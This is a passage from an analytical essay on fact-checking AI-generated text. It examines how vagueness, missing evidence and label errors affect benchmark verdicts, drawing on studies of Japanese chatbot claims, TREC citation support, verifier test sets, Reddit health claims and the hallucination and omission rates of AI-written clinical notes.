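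The rule for combining the three annotators' labels has the opposite effect. A claim counts as "unevaluable" only if all three chose that label. Otherwise, the researchers ignore any "unevaluable" labels and use the rest. If two annotators think a claim is too vague to judge and the third thinks a page supports it, the researchers record it as supported. If the third thinks the pages don't settle it, they record it as lacking information. Careful annotators are most likely to disagree about borderline claims, so this rule could easily remove most of those claims from the "unevaluable" row.

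According to Niwa's dataset card for JSFactCheckBench (2026), the published data contain one combined label per claim, so outsiders can't recount the labels by majority. The annotators also had a comment field for borderline cases, but that field was not published.

To check their labels, the researchers had two more annotators relabel 50 claims, and all three sets of factuality labels matched on 94 per cent. But these annotators were given the passage behind the original judgement, and the guidelines don't call for a passage when a claim is unevaluable or lacks enough information. The check is therefore much better evidence about supported and refuted claims than about the two labels that matter here.

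The table also depends on the extraction step, which may have removed vague wording before any annotator saw it, because its prompt calls for concrete, checkable statements. Extraction can also make a clear sentence underspecified. Liu, Zhang and colleagues had four people examine 451 statements that an earlier program had extracted from chatbot answers, and about 13 per cent were incomplete. In half of those, the program had dropped a condition. For example, one chatbot had written that the price of gold could fall by 20 to 50 per cent or more if demand for gold jewellery disappeared, and the program kept the fall but left out the condition. The VeriFact prompt is supposed to prevent this, but Niwa and colleagues ran it on a smaller model than any of the three that Liu, Zhang and colleagues used to detect such gaps.

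### Vague claims under the other labels

Some of the vague claims appear elsewhere in the table. One chatbot claimed that calling an ambulance in Japan "normally" costs money. "Normally" has no sharp boundary, but the annotators marked the claim refuted because the service is free. The claim is clearly wrong despite its vague wording, as it is when 12 patients out of 200 are called "most".

In the example on the dataset card, a chatbot wrote that dairy cows kept on pasture may live longer than cows kept in barns, but that this depends on conditions and nobody can say so in general. The annotators marked the first part as supported because an agricultural website states that grazing lengthens cattle's lives. They were surely right, but "may live longer" is so weak a claim that hardly any evidence could have refuted it. Russell remarked that vague beliefs are safer, and this applies to hedged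 beliefs too.

Annotators could also label a vague factual claim "not enough information", although the guidelines' two examples of that label are not especially vague. One is the claim that the baseball player Ohtani was born at 21:03 on 5 July 1994, which is exact, but the pages don't give the time. The other is the claim that, according to sources close to the matter, there was a non-public agreement. This is vaguer, but an annotator's main difficulty would be that no page reports the agreement.

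A related Japanese dataset better shows how people handle vague claims of fact. For *Constructing a Japanese Verdict Prediction Dataset for Fact-Checking of LLM-Generated Texts* (Masano, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026), pairs of annotators compared claims from a chatbot with passages of text, using separate labels for explicit, inferred and partial support. One claim was that the Great Fire of Meireki "burned down Edo". The passage states that the fire burned many samurai residences and townhouses and the main enclosure of Edo Castle. Annotators can disagree about whether these mean the same thing, because "burned down" doesn't specify how much of a city must be destroyed. But the dispute is between explicit and inferred support, and with JSFactCheckBench's coarser labels both sides would presumably have chosen "supported".

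The two annotators' agreement in that study was low, with a kappa of 0.48 on answers to quiz questions and 0.34 on answers to ordinary chat requests. Masano and colleagues print the full tables of the annotators' choices, so kappa can be recalculated with the three degrees of support merged into one label and the two degrees of refutation into another. It rises to about 0.65 and 0.47. More than four fifths of the remaining disagreements are between some form of support and "not enough information". Masano and colleagues attribute many of these to the question of how much a reader may infer, or to passages that the search had cut off. In one case, a passage named the Rust Belt and later listed states with car factories, but never said that those states were in the Rust Belt.

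### How far missing evidence outweighs wording

The table supports the limited conclusion that missing evidence kept more of these claims from being checked than wording that couldn't be evaluated, by about three to one overall and six to one among direct answers.

Even if all 23 unevaluable direct answers were vague, which is a generous assumption, vagueness would have blocked the checking of fewer claims than missing evidence did, unless at least 59 of the 140 claims marked as short of information were really cases of vagueness too. Nothing in the guidelines suggests a share that high, although only a fresh reading of the 140 could rule it out.

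The "not enough information" row includes 48 claims that, according to the dataset card, deny that something happened when none of the pages mentions the event. The guidelines, however, tell annotators to mark such denials as supported, and give the example that the Japan Meteorological Agency has not announced that extreme heat will begin in April 2024. How to treat events that the sources don't mention is a problem in checking rumours, but it is separate from vagueness. Even if all 48 were counted as direct answers, the row would still hold 92 claims, four times the number of unevaluable ones.

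"Short of information" here means that about ten pages from a single search did not settle the claim. The annotators could not follow links, log in or pay to read an article, and the researchers had excluded PDF files because long documents take too long to read. The legal citation checkers had the same problem when CourtListener lacked a real case. More searching could probably settle many of the 559 claims, but it would not settle the claim that the government should be more transparent.

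### Models checking the same claims

After removing the unevaluable claims, Niwa and colleagues also had six language models label the remaining 1,738. Four were small Japanese models with publicly available weights, and the other two were OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Sonnet 5. The table shows each model's accuracy when it was given the claim and text from the page the annotators had used to check it.

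| Model | Direct answers | Supplementary claims | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Swallow | 56.3% | 68.7% | 12.4 |
| Sonnet 5 | 67.0% | 77.0% | 10.0 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Japanese | 64.8% | 72.5% | 7.7 |
| Qwen3-Swallow | 69.7% | 75.4% | 5.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 70.7% | 74.7% | 4.0 |
| LLM-jp-4 | 71.0% | 74.6% | 3.6 |

Every model was less accurate on direct answers than on supplementary claims, though the gap is statistically significant only for the three models at the top of the table. A program that called everything "supported" would get 54.3 per cent of the direct answers right, so Llama-3.1-Swallow was hardly checking them. Overall scores hide this weakness on direct answers because supplementary claims outnumber them by about five to two. Sonnet 5 had the highest overall accuracy of the six but was the worst of the four best models on direct answers.

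Niwa and colleagues do not explain the gap. The mix of labels is nearly identical in the two groups, so it doesn't cause the difference, and they had already removed the claims that all three annotators called unevaluable. Vague claims that remained could still contribute, but there is no obvious reason for them to be more common among direct answers.

Giving a model the right passage made a bigger difference. Macro-F1 averages a model's performance over the three labels, and a perfect score is 1. GPT-5.1 scored 0.549 from memory, 0.770 with the passage the annotators had quoted, and 0.700 when it had to find the relevant text among up to ten pages. Llama-3.1-Swallow scored 0.444 from memory and 0.691 with the passage, but only 0.458 with the pages.

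The four small models also performed much worse when given the chatbot's whole answer around the claim. LLM-jp-4 labelled 54 per cent of claims "supported" when given the quoted passage, and 93 per cent when the question and full answer were added, even though its instructions were to judge only the claim. The same addition lowered macro-F1 by about 0.06 for GPT-5.1 and about 0.01 for Sonnet 5.

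## Does the document support the sentence?

The annotators in Japan had to work from whatever pages a search turned up. Much of the research on checking AI output leaves out the search. A checker receives one document and one sentence and decides whether the document supports the sentence. Whether the sentence is true doesn't matter, so a recipe for leek soup does not support "Lisbon is the capital of Portugal". Researchers call a supported sentence *attributable*, a term that *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021) formally defined. Developers use programs called fact verifiers to make this decision, both to score language models and to reward them in training for factual output.

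Checking whether a document supports a sentence is the same task as checking whether a real case supports the point a brief cites it for. When two checkers read the same page and disagree, the search for sources can't be the cause.

### Support comes in degrees

The TREC RAG track is a yearly research contest for systems that answer questions with citations, judged with help from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Assessors mark each sentence of an answer as having full, partial or no support in the passage it cites. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) scores these as 1, 0.5 and 0. The instructions in *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (2025) use a finer scale, from −1 for a fully refuted claim to 1 for a fully supported one, in steps of 0.1.

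Partial support in the TREC sense means that the passage contains some of the sentence's information but not the rest. This is not always vague, because a checker who split the sentence in two could often give a definite verdict on each half. Splitting doesn't settle how far a passage may fall short of the sentence's exact words and still count as support.

People and models often disagree on this scale. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared human assessors with OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,742 pairs of sentence and passage. The human and GPT-4o chose the same label for 56 per cent of pairs, which works out at a kappa of about 0.33. The disagreements mostly involved "partial". In 15 per cent of all pairs, GPT-4o chose "partial" and the human chose "no support".

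Some of these disagreements came from simple mistakes. In one case, the human assessor found no support for a sentence saying that Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19, although the passage gave both their ages as 19. Another person then judged a sample of the disagreements from scratch. When the first assessor had not seen GPT-4o's label, the second agreed with GPT-4o in 51 per cent of cases, with the first assessor in 31 per cent, and with neither in 18 per cent.

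Raters seem to agree more when the evidence is short. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), two people and a model graded 70 clinical claims against word-for-word quotations, also on a three-level scale, and each pair of raters agreed on about 90 per cent of the claims. There is less to overlook in a quotation than in a TREC passage of 500 to 1,000 characters.

The disagreements in *SimInter* (2026) look more like what a vague boundary would produce. Three people graded 105 claims on a four-level scale, and any two were within one level of each other 97 or 98 per cent of the time. But in 32 per cent of the comparisons one chose "supported" and the other "partially supported", and the strictest grader used "supported" far less often than the other two. The graders seem to have roughly agreed on how strong the support was but drawn the line between those two levels in different places.

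### From 14 datasets to 159 disputed pairs

*Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to separate unclear cases from plain mistakes. The researchers took document-sentence pairs that earlier annotators had labelled from 14 public datasets, which cover news summaries, chatbot answers, meetings, scientific claims and financial tables. They aimed for 100 pairs from each of 12 datasets and 300 from each of the two that need the most reasoning, with the document supporting the sentence in half the pairs.

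To select the pairs, the researchers had Meta's Llama 3.1 405B read each sentence without its document and class it as verifiable, ambiguous or unverifiable, with instructions to avoid "verifiable" when in doubt. This filter removed about 42 per cent of the sentences. Another removed a further 3 per cent that copied the document almost word for word and were too easy. After they balanced the labels and removed some duplicates, 1,749 pairs remained.

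Four models (o3-mini, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 405B) then judged each pair and wrote out their reasoning. In 40 per cent of the pairs, at least one contradicted the original label. Three judges, all GPT-4o-mini with different instructions, checked the reasoning in those cases for completeness, logical coherence and faithfulness to the document. The researchers kept a pair only if all three approved, which left 344.

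Five of the researchers inspected these pairs by hand, at about four minutes each, with two researchers to a pair. They answered whether the model's reasoning was correct and whether anything about it was debatable. If both found it correct and not debatable, they counted the original label as wrong. If both found it incorrect and not debatable, they counted the model as wrong. They counted all other pairs as ambiguous. At first the two annotators agreed on only 52.4 per cent of the pairs, so they reviewed their disagreements to correct mistakes. They ended with 159 ambiguous pairs (9.1 per cent of the 1,749), 117 mislabelled ones (6.7 per cent) and 68 errors by the models.

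"Ambiguous" is a much wider category here than "borderline", because one annotator who sees something debatable is enough to put a pair in it.

### Why the pairs were ambiguous

Seo and colleagues sorted the 159 pairs by main cause. The numbers of pairs below follow from their percentages.

| Cause | Share | Pairs | Example | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual | 37.7% | 60 | The sentence is about the photographer Terry Richardson, and the document only calls him "Richardson" | A document with his full name |
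| Linguistic | 29.6% | 47 | The sentence says that the bookmaker Paddy Power apologised for a tweet. In the document the firm deletes it and explains that it was a joke and "no offense was meant" | A decision about what counts as an apology |
| Knowledge | 20.1% | 32 | The verdict depends on knowing that "United" and "the Red Devils" are both Manchester United | Looking it up |
| Numerical | 10.1% | 16 | The document gives an average weight of 197.9 pounds, and the sentence has "around 198 pounds" | A rule about rounding |
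| Others | 2.5% | 4 | | |

Only the Paddy Power sentence is borderline because of vagueness. Everybody can read what the spokesman said, but people could still disagree about whether it was an apology, because "apologise" has no sharp boundary between real contrition and a grudging explanation. Further research into the tweet would not settle this. The Richardson sentence is very probably about the right man, and reading one more page would confirm it.

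The linguistic category covers two problems, words or sentence structures with several meanings and wording that is "inherently vague or open-ended". Seo and colleagues don't report how the 47 pairs divide between them. They also gave each pair a single main cause even where several could apply, so some vague wording may be counted under other categories. For instance, the sentence about Terry Richardson also calls him "prolific".

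### Rounding

Few people would deny that 197.9 is "around 198". The pair probably ended up in the ambiguous group because the annotators' instructions listed rounding as possibly debatable, with the example of a document that has 1001 and a sentence that has 1000. Rounding causes disputes mainly when there is no written rule or when two checkers follow different rules.

The rules in use differ. In *DailyReport* (2026), the model that judges answers must reject any difference between figures with the same number of digits but may accept rounding if the number of digits differs. So it can accept 100 for 100.1 but must reject 110 for 100. Oddly, this rule would accept 5 for 4.8, an error of about 4 per cent, and reject 1000 for 1001, an error of 0.1 per cent. *A Multi-Agent Approach for Claim Verification from Tabular Data Documents* (2026) also accepts 5 for 4.8, and adds that a checker should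 read words such as "substantial" relative to the scale of the results, which makes the check a matter of judgement rather than arithmetic.

*Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (2025) takes the better approach of attaching the rule to the number. A figure can require an exact match, a match after rounding to a stated number of decimals, or a match within a stated tolerance if the sentence contains a word such as "about". A routine calculation then determines whether "around 198" passes. The tolerance is somewhat arbitrary, but everyone can apply it the same way.

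Some rounding problems are due to a lack of evidence. *From Prose to Properties* (2026), which used programs to test claims in research papers, describes a reported gain of 21.8 points between scores of 79.1 and 57.3. Rounding could have shifted each score by up to 0.05, so the true gain could be anywhere from 21.7 to 21.9. Checking whether 21.8 is correct to one decimal place requires the unrounded results. Seven of the study's 14 inconclusive verdicts were of this kind.

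Rounding seldom does harm in practice. A more dangerous error is attaching a correctly copied number to the wrong company, period or unit. *NumTrace* (2026), which audits the work of AI financial analysts, therefore tests the digits separately from these details. If a filing has $542 and a sentence gives "$0.54 million", the sentence passes the test on digits but fails on the unit, and it would be wrong under any rounding rule.

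### 42, 9.1 or 2.7 per cent

One study thus yields three very different answers to the question of how much text is too unclear to check.

| Rate | What it counts | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| 42% | Sentences that a model found ambiguous or unverifiable without their documents | Sentences drawn from the datasets |
| 9.1% | Pairs with a debatable point, or on which two annotators could not agree | The 1,749 pairs left after filtering |
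| 2.7% | Pairs whose main problem was the wording (47 of 1,749) | The same 1,749 |

We can learn very little about vagueness from the 42 per cent figure. Seo and colleagues print ten examples of rejected sentences, including "The band will be inducted anyway" and "Employees have 52 days to accept". All ten are underspecified (these two don't identify the band or the employer), and many would be clear to someone who had read the preceding sentence. The Japanese researchers avoided much of this problem by having a model replace pronouns with names before anyone checked the claims.

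The rate also varies widely by source. When Seo and colleagues ran the filter again on 100 sentences from each dataset, it rejected 6 from one and 85 from another. They designed it to pass only sentences that were certainly verifiable, and they caution that it rejects some verifiable ones too.

The most relevant figure for vagueness is 2.7 per cent. The share of truly vague pairs is probably lower, because the linguistic group also includes double meanings. But the 1,749 pairs had already passed a filter designed to remove unclear sentences, including those "too vague to confirm or refute", so a sentence such as "the programme was fairly successful" may never have reached the annotators. The rate of vagueness in AI prose in general could therefore be higher than 2.7 per cent.

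The 9.1 per cent is a lower bound even for this sample, because nobody inspected the other 1,405 pairs. All four models had agreed with the original label on roughly 1,050 of those. A borderline sentence goes unnoticed if the first annotator and the four models happen to give it the same label. Seo and colleagues judged from preliminary experiments that few problem cases remained, but if 5 per cent of the uninspected pairs were ambiguous, the total would rise from 9.1 to about 13 per cent.

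A balanced test set also does not give the rate at which ambiguous sentences occur naturally. The researchers fixed the share of unsupported sentences at half so that a verifier could not score well by giving the same answer every time. If 4 per cent of supported sentences and 14 per cent of unsupported ones are ambiguous, the rate is 9 per cent in a balanced set but 5 per cent in output where nine sentences out of ten are supported. The rate also varies by dataset. Annotators found one ambiguous pair among the 90 from SciFact, a set of scientific claims, and 14 among the 100 from ExpertQA, a set of answers to experts' questions. Seo and colleagues warn against applying their combined figure of 16 per cent for ambiguous and mislabelled pairs to the original datasets.

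### What cleaning the test did to the rankings

Having found the faulty pairs, the researchers corrected the 117 wrong labels and set the 159 ambiguous pairs aside. They then compared how nine verifiers scored before and after. The scores are macro-F1, here out of 100. These were the top five before the cleaning:

| Verifier | Before (rank) | After (rank) | On the ambiguous pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
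| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 (1) | 86.0 (1) | 26.7 |
| MiniCheck 7B | 73.4 (2) | 81.2 (5) | 30.9 |
| o1 | 72.7 (3) | 85.4 (2) | 9.4 |
| R1-Qwen2.5 32B | 70.8 (4) | 82.9 (3) | 8.7 |
| R1-Llama3.3 70B | 69.7 (5) | 81.7 (4) | 11.1 |

MiniCheck, a small model trained specially for this task, fell from second place to fifth. Ambiguity can't explain all of this change, because the researchers both dropped the ambiguous pairs and corrected the labels. If one treats the scores as simple accuracy, each step explains about half of o1's gain of 12.7 points. Wrong labels can change a ranking even without vagueness. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) found only a weak correlation between the rankings before and after correction in a test of writing database queries.

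The scores on the ambiguous pairs are strangely low. o1 scored 9.4, while tossing a coin would score more than 30. Seo and colleagues suggest that the original datasets followed different conventions for unclear cases. The selection method must also explain part of it, because a pair could only enter the group if at least one of the four models had contradicted its label, and a model that reasons like those four will tend to contradict it too. For the same reason, the cleaning may have favoured general-purpose models over MiniCheck, whose verdicts matched the old labels more often. The researchers left the four selecting models out of the ranking to avoid this bias, but o1 comes from the same company as two of them and was given the same instructions.

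Under those instructions, a sentence was attributable if the document "strongly implied" it, which is itself a vague standard. The researchers also tried a stricter version, which made a sentence unattributable if any information was missing and included nine worked examples. o1 called 136 of the 159 ambiguous pairs attributable under the looser wording and 96 under the stricter one. Among the 47 linguistic pairs, the number fell from 38 to 26. The examples may have caused some of the change, but much of the disagreement about these pairs seems to be about where to put the cut-off, which the person writing the instructions can decide.

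Published accuracy scores for verifiers therefore need a margin for faulty labels. On the original 1,749 pairs, a perfect verifier would have been marked wrong on all 117 mislabelled ones. If it also matched the label on only half of the ambiguous ones, it would have scored about 89 per cent. A lead of 0.7 points on such a test, such as MiniCheck's over o1 before the cleaning, doesn't show which verifier is better. Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, ran five leading automatic measures of factual accuracy on 11 datasets and found that the measures were inconsistent with one another and often misjudged how accurate a system was.

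## Medical claims and clinical notes

Medicine includes some of the hardest and easiest material to check. A health claim on social media has no source document to check it against, and the trial that would settle it may never have taken place. When an AI system writes a note on a doctor's appointment, a checker can compare the note line by line with a transcript of what the doctor and patient said.

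### Twenty health claims from Reddit

In *Decide less, communicate more* (2025), Joseph, Chen and colleagues asked clinical experts to check 20 health claims posted on Reddit, each shown in its original post. A program searched about 800,000 abstracts of randomised controlled trials, which assign patients to treatments by chance, and picked ten for each claim. The experts marked whether the patients, treatment and outcome in each abstract matched the claim, and whether the abstract supported it. They then rated the whole set from "supports" to "refutes", or chose "inconclusive" or "no relevant abstracts". They could add a second verdict based on their own clinical knowledge. Each claim took about 20 minutes.

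The study ran in three rounds of ten, five and five claims, and the researchers met the experts in each round to discuss disagreements. After the first 15 claims, the researchers realised that the experts were often interpreting the same claim differently, so for the last five they supplied a short description of the patient group, treatment and outcome. For one post, the patients had cystic fibrosis, the treatment was pineapple juice, and the outcome was less inflammation or fewer sinus problems.

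The table gives the agreement scores as Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters. A negative score means less agreement than chance would produce.

| What the experts judged | First 10 claims | Next 5 claims | Last 5 claims, with descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the patients match? | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Does the treatment match? | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.71 |
| Does the outcome match? | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
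| Is the abstract relevant overall? | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Does the abstract support the claim? | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Verdict from all the abstracts | 0.19 | −0.01 | 0.12 |
| Verdict from the expert's own knowledge | not reported | −0.12 | −0.18 |

The descriptions seem to have helped the experts agree on whether a trial tested the right treatment, but on little else. Each round used very few claims, and the claims differed between rounds, so the smaller differences in agreement aren't meaningful.

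The kappa of 0.12 for the final verdict makes the experts look more divided than they were. Of the 25 verdicts in the last round, 20 were "no relevant abstracts", and on three of the five claims all five experts chose it. Those counts and the published kappa imply that any two experts gave the same verdict about 70 per cent of the time. Because most verdicts were the same, chance alone would produce about 66 per cent agreement, so kappa is close to zero. The experts mostly agreed that they had no relevant evidence, and they found a relevant trial in only five verdicts, far too few to show how often doctors disagree about whether a health claim is true.

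### Why the experts disagreed

Missing evidence was the biggest obstacle, even though Joseph and colleagues had used a program to remove claims that no trial could test. Nobody can ethically assign people to smoke, and nobody is likely to run a trial of grapefruit in people who take the epilepsy drug oxcarbazepine. Other kinds of study can sometimes settle a claim that no trial supports, which is how doctors know that smoking causes lung cancer. The experts did not have such studies in front of them, and the researchers suggest adding them.

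Several claims were vague. One poster wrote that pineapple juice is "good for sinus issues", and the experts wanted to know how quickly it was supposed to work. They also objected that less inflammation should not be the only test. Another poster mentioned herbs that help with "regulating the cycle", which some experts took to mean milder menstrual symptoms and others took to mean skipping periods altogether. Only the posters could say what they meant.

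The clearest case of ambiguity came from a patient with lupus, a disease in which the immune system attacks the body. The patient was due to take prednisone, a steroid, together with the drug Cytoxan, and wrote that the prednisone was "to bring the inflammation down in my kidneys". Six people explained their verdicts on this claim. One judged the two drugs together and thought the abstracts supported the claim, while another judged prednisone alone and thought they partly refuted it. A third found no relevant abstract, because every patient in the trials had received a drug like prednisone, so no trial compared patients with and without one. Disagreements like this led the researchers to add the descriptions.

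The post about herbs also rested on a premise that the experts considered false. The writer had noticed that her medication for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) seemed to stop working in the last ten days of her menstrual cycle, and she wondered whether herbs might help. Some experts counted the false premise against the claim about herbs, and others ignored it. Joseph and colleagues worry that a verdict of "true" on the herbs would imply that the premise was true too. A checker could avoid this by checking the premise as a separate claim and reporting both results. Whether the cycle affects the drug is a factual question, though it may be hard to answer.

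The last kind of disagreement involves vagueness. Suppose the person who posted about pineapple juice meant relief within a few days. Joseph and colleagues say the claim is then technically false, but one expert might call that a minor inaccuracy, since the juice may help slowly, while another might call it a serious falsehood that could mislead patients. More detail about pineapples will not settle where "partially refutes" ends and "refutes" begins. The two experts agree about the juice and disagree only about the label. In the study, experts who chose different labels often wrote similar explanations and accepted each other's reasoning when they met.

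The paper does not count the disagreements of each kind, so it can't show what share were borderline. It concludes that a medical fact-checker should hold a conversation with the person asking instead of issuing a verdict. That would deal with the pineapple juice and the herbs, because the system could ask what the poster meant, but it would not help where no trial has been run. The posts also come from patients writing informally, and chatbots may well leave out less, so the 80 per cent figure can't be used to estimate how often AI-written claims lack evidence.

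### Do the cited pages support the answer?

Chatbots that answer medical questions often cite web pages, which gives a checker a starting point. *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes SourceCheckup, a program that tests these citations. It generates questions like those people ask on medical forums, collects a chatbot's answers and sources, and splits each answer into statements. A language model then decides whether the source supports each statement. According to Everything PR News, the published study covered 800 questions and about 58,000 statement-source pairs.

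The result resembles what Magesh and colleagues found with legal research tools. As *When fluency outpaces provenance* summarises it, working links did not ensure that the sources fully supported the answers, even when the chatbot searched for sources before answering. The same article distinguishes three questions about a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is adequate for the user's situation and intentions. The first two also arise for citations in court filings. The third is a judgement criterion, and a source can fail it badly while passing the other two. For example, a trial in healthy young men might fully support a sentence about a drug's side effects but be a poor guide for a pregnant woman.

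Doctors reviewed hundreds of statements to check the program's verdicts. An earlier version of the paper, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), reports that the program agreed with the consensus of three American doctors 88 per cent of the time. Stanford HAI's *Generating medical errors*, an account by the researchers, adds that the program matched the consensus more often than the doctors matched one another.

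A program that is only as good as a doctor can still match the majority of a panel of doctors more often than two doctors match each other. Suppose every doctor gives the right yes-or-no answer 90 per cent of the time, and that their mistakes are independent. Two doctors will then agree 82 per cent of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). The majority of three doctors will be right about 97 per cent of the time, because it is wrong only when at least two of them are wrong about the same statement. A fourth doctor, no better than the others, will match that majority 88 per cent of the time, because the majority is right more often than any one doctor.

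In this example, the doctors disagree about 18 per cent of the statements even though none is borderline. The real doctors' disagreements therefore do not necessarily mean that some sources gave vague or partial support.

### Notes checked against the consultation

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, had doctors compare AI-written notes with transcripts from PriMock, a public set of mock general practice consultations. GPT-4 wrote most of the notes, in 18 runs of 25 consultations with different instructions or workflows. Two of the 50 doctors reviewed each note. They marked a sentence in the note as a hallucination if nothing in the transcript supported it, and a sentence in the transcript as an omission if it was clinically relevant and missing from the note. They rated an error "major" if it could change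 the diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected, and "minor" otherwise. If the two disagreed, a senior clinician decided.

| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences reviewed | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Errors | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Rated major | 84 (44% of the errors) | 286 (16.7% of the errors) |
| Rated minor | 107 | 1,426 |
| Major errors per 100 notes | 19 | 64 |

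A hallucination was much more likely than an omission to be major, as Asgari and colleagues emphasise, but there were so many more omissions that major omissions outnumbered major hallucinations by more than three to one. The two percentages in the second row are also hard to compare, because one is a share of a short note and the other a share of a long conversation.

The 1.47 per cent is an average over all 18 runs, not the rate of any single product. One run scored notes that clinicians had written. Another, in which GPT-4 first extracted a list of facts and then wrote the note from the list, produced 54 of the 191 hallucinations. The best runs did much better than the average. One had three hallucinations in 25 notes, two of them major, and no major omissions. Everyone who wrote the paper worked for Tortus AI, and the first prompts they tested came from the company's own product, so an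 independent audit would be stronger evidence. The model also dates from 2023.

*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for studies of medical summaries, cites published hallucination rates from 1.47 to 61.6 per cent, and the Tortus figure is the lowest. Part of the variation is probably due to whether studies count sentences or notes. The notes in the Tortus study average 29 sentences, so if the hallucinations were scattered at random, about 35 per cent of the notes would contain at least one. Counting faulty notes instead of faulty sentences would then give a rate more than 20 times higher from the same data.

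Checkers hardly ever lack the evidence to judge the notes, compared with the Reddit claims, because they only have to decide whether the transcript supports each sentence. A note that passes can still be wrong or incomplete. The patient may have misremembered the dose, or the doctor may have noticed a rash and not mentioned it aloud. A real AI note-taker must also transcribe the speech first, and if it mishears a drug name, the note will match the faulty transcript.

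### Plain errors and errors of degree

Asgari and colleagues sort the 191 hallucinations into four types. Eighty-two were fabrications (details that nobody mentioned) and 56 were negations (denials of a clinically relevant fact). Another 33 mixed up unrelated topics, and 20 gave a cause for a condition without explicit support from the transcript.

The negations are the easiest errors to judge and, in the researchers' view, the most worrying. They contradicted what someone had said in the appointment, and they mostly appeared in the note's treatment plan. The unsupported causes are more open to dispute. If a patient complains of headaches and then talks at length about a stressful job, doctors may disagree about whether the conversation implies that the job causes the headaches. Even if every unsupported cause and mixed-up topic were arguable, that would be 53 of the 191 errors, or 28 per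 cent.

That figure isn't an upper limit, because none of the four types is specific to words of degree, and the paper doesn't count wrong drugs or doses separately either. If a patient says "it hurts a bit" and the note has "severe pain", a reviewer would presumably call it a fabrication, and no competent colleague would object. Nearly everyone would accept "mild pain", but reviewers could disagree about "moderate pain". Some of the 82 fabrications may be borderline cases like that one.

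If the doctor said "stable" in the appointment, a note that repeats the word is accurate, even though the word is vague and it may be hard to tell whether the patient really is stable. The doctor made the judgement and remains responsible for it. Vague words are more of a problem when the system chooses them itself, for instance by turning a blood pressure reading into "well controlled". One of the better-performing prompts told the model to be "ultra-precise", to avoid generalising terms and to preserve any quantities in the transcript. The researchers changed several instructions at once, so it is unclear how much this one helped, but it would make the notes easier to check even if it didn't reduce the error rate.

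Elsewhere the recorded errors are mostly clear-cut. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* tested summaries of reports on thrombectomy, a procedure to remove a clot from an artery in the brain, and found hallucination rates of 23 to 25 per cent. About 45 per cent of the hallucinations gave the wrong side for the vessel, which can be checked without a cut-off, and another 31 per cent named the wrong vessel as the one reopened. One summary described a successful procedure as unsuccessful. Success could in principle be a matter of degree, but stroke doctors normally define it by a grade on a standard scale.

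MDedge, a medical news site, quotes Wael Salloum of the clinical AI company Mendel describing summaries that included "no known drug allergies" for patients whose records listed allergies. An error like that could kill someone, and anyone who can read the record can see it.

The word of degree "effective" did cause trouble in the Reddit study. Several experts agreed that patients with lupus did better on the combined drugs, but some called the claim supported and others partially supported. They also disagreed about which drugs the claim covered, so it is impossible to say how much of the split was about the standard for "effective".

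So most of the harmful errors these studies describe are clear-cut, though the studies were better able to find clear-cut errors than borderline ones. When two reviewers of a clinical note disagreed, the senior clinician's decision replaced both opinions. Borderline errors would most likely be among these disagreements, but the main text of the paper doesn't report how many there were.

### What a note leaves out

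An omission leaves no sentence in the note to test, so a reviewer has to read the whole conversation and decide whether the note should have included each remark. In the Tortus study, that meant reading about 110 sentences per consultation, compared with 29 in the note.

A summary is supposed to leave things out, so an omission counts as an error only if the missing fact mattered. The reviewers had to judge this twice, first when they asked whether the remark was clinically relevant and again when they asked whether leaving it out could change the diagnosis or treatment. Asgari and colleagues acknowledge that the best rate of omission depends on the context and on who will read the note.

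Many omissions are still easy to judge. If a patient mentions a penicillin allergy and the traffic, and leaves with a prescription for an antibiotic, the allergy belongs in the note and the traffic does not. But even when the missing fact is precise, whether it mattered can be borderline. Suppose a patient's father had a heart attack at 58. This clearly matters if the patient has chest pain and hardly matters if he has a sprained ankle. If he has come about tiredness, two good doctors who both heard the conversation might disagree about whether leaving it out was a major error, or an error at all.

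A small change in where reviewers draw the line between major and minor errors would change the results considerably. If 5 per cent of the 1,426 minor omissions were borderline and a stricter panel called them major, the number of major omissions would rise by 71, or a quarter. Reclassifying 5 per cent of the minor hallucinations would add only five major ones.

Doctors also seem to have a less definite standard for completeness than for correctness. In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, clinicians rated notes from 1 to 5. Of the doctors' notes, 91 per cent got full marks for correctness but only 45 per cent for completeness. For the AI-written notes, the figures were 65 and 25 per cent. Some of the doctors' notes may have been incomplete, but it is easier to say that a note has no mistakes than that nothing is missing.

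Asgari and colleagues still measured large improvements. Over one series of prompt changes, major omissions fell from 61 to 0 in 25 notes and minor ones from 130 to 54. Disagreement over borderline cases could not plausibly explain a drop that large, but it might matter a great deal in choosing between two systems with, say, ten and twelve major omissions.

Some omissions can be turned into claims that are easy to check. One prompt in the study required the note to state whether the patient had drug allergies, and separately told the model to mark a problem's status as unknown if the transcript didn't give it. When the allergy field is required, a forgotten allergy becomes "none" or "unknown", which is false if the transcript records one, so a reviewer no longer has to notice that something is missing. This works only for facts that somebody thought to put on the form, which might not include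 the father's heart attack.

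## Political news answers judged by expert fact-checkers

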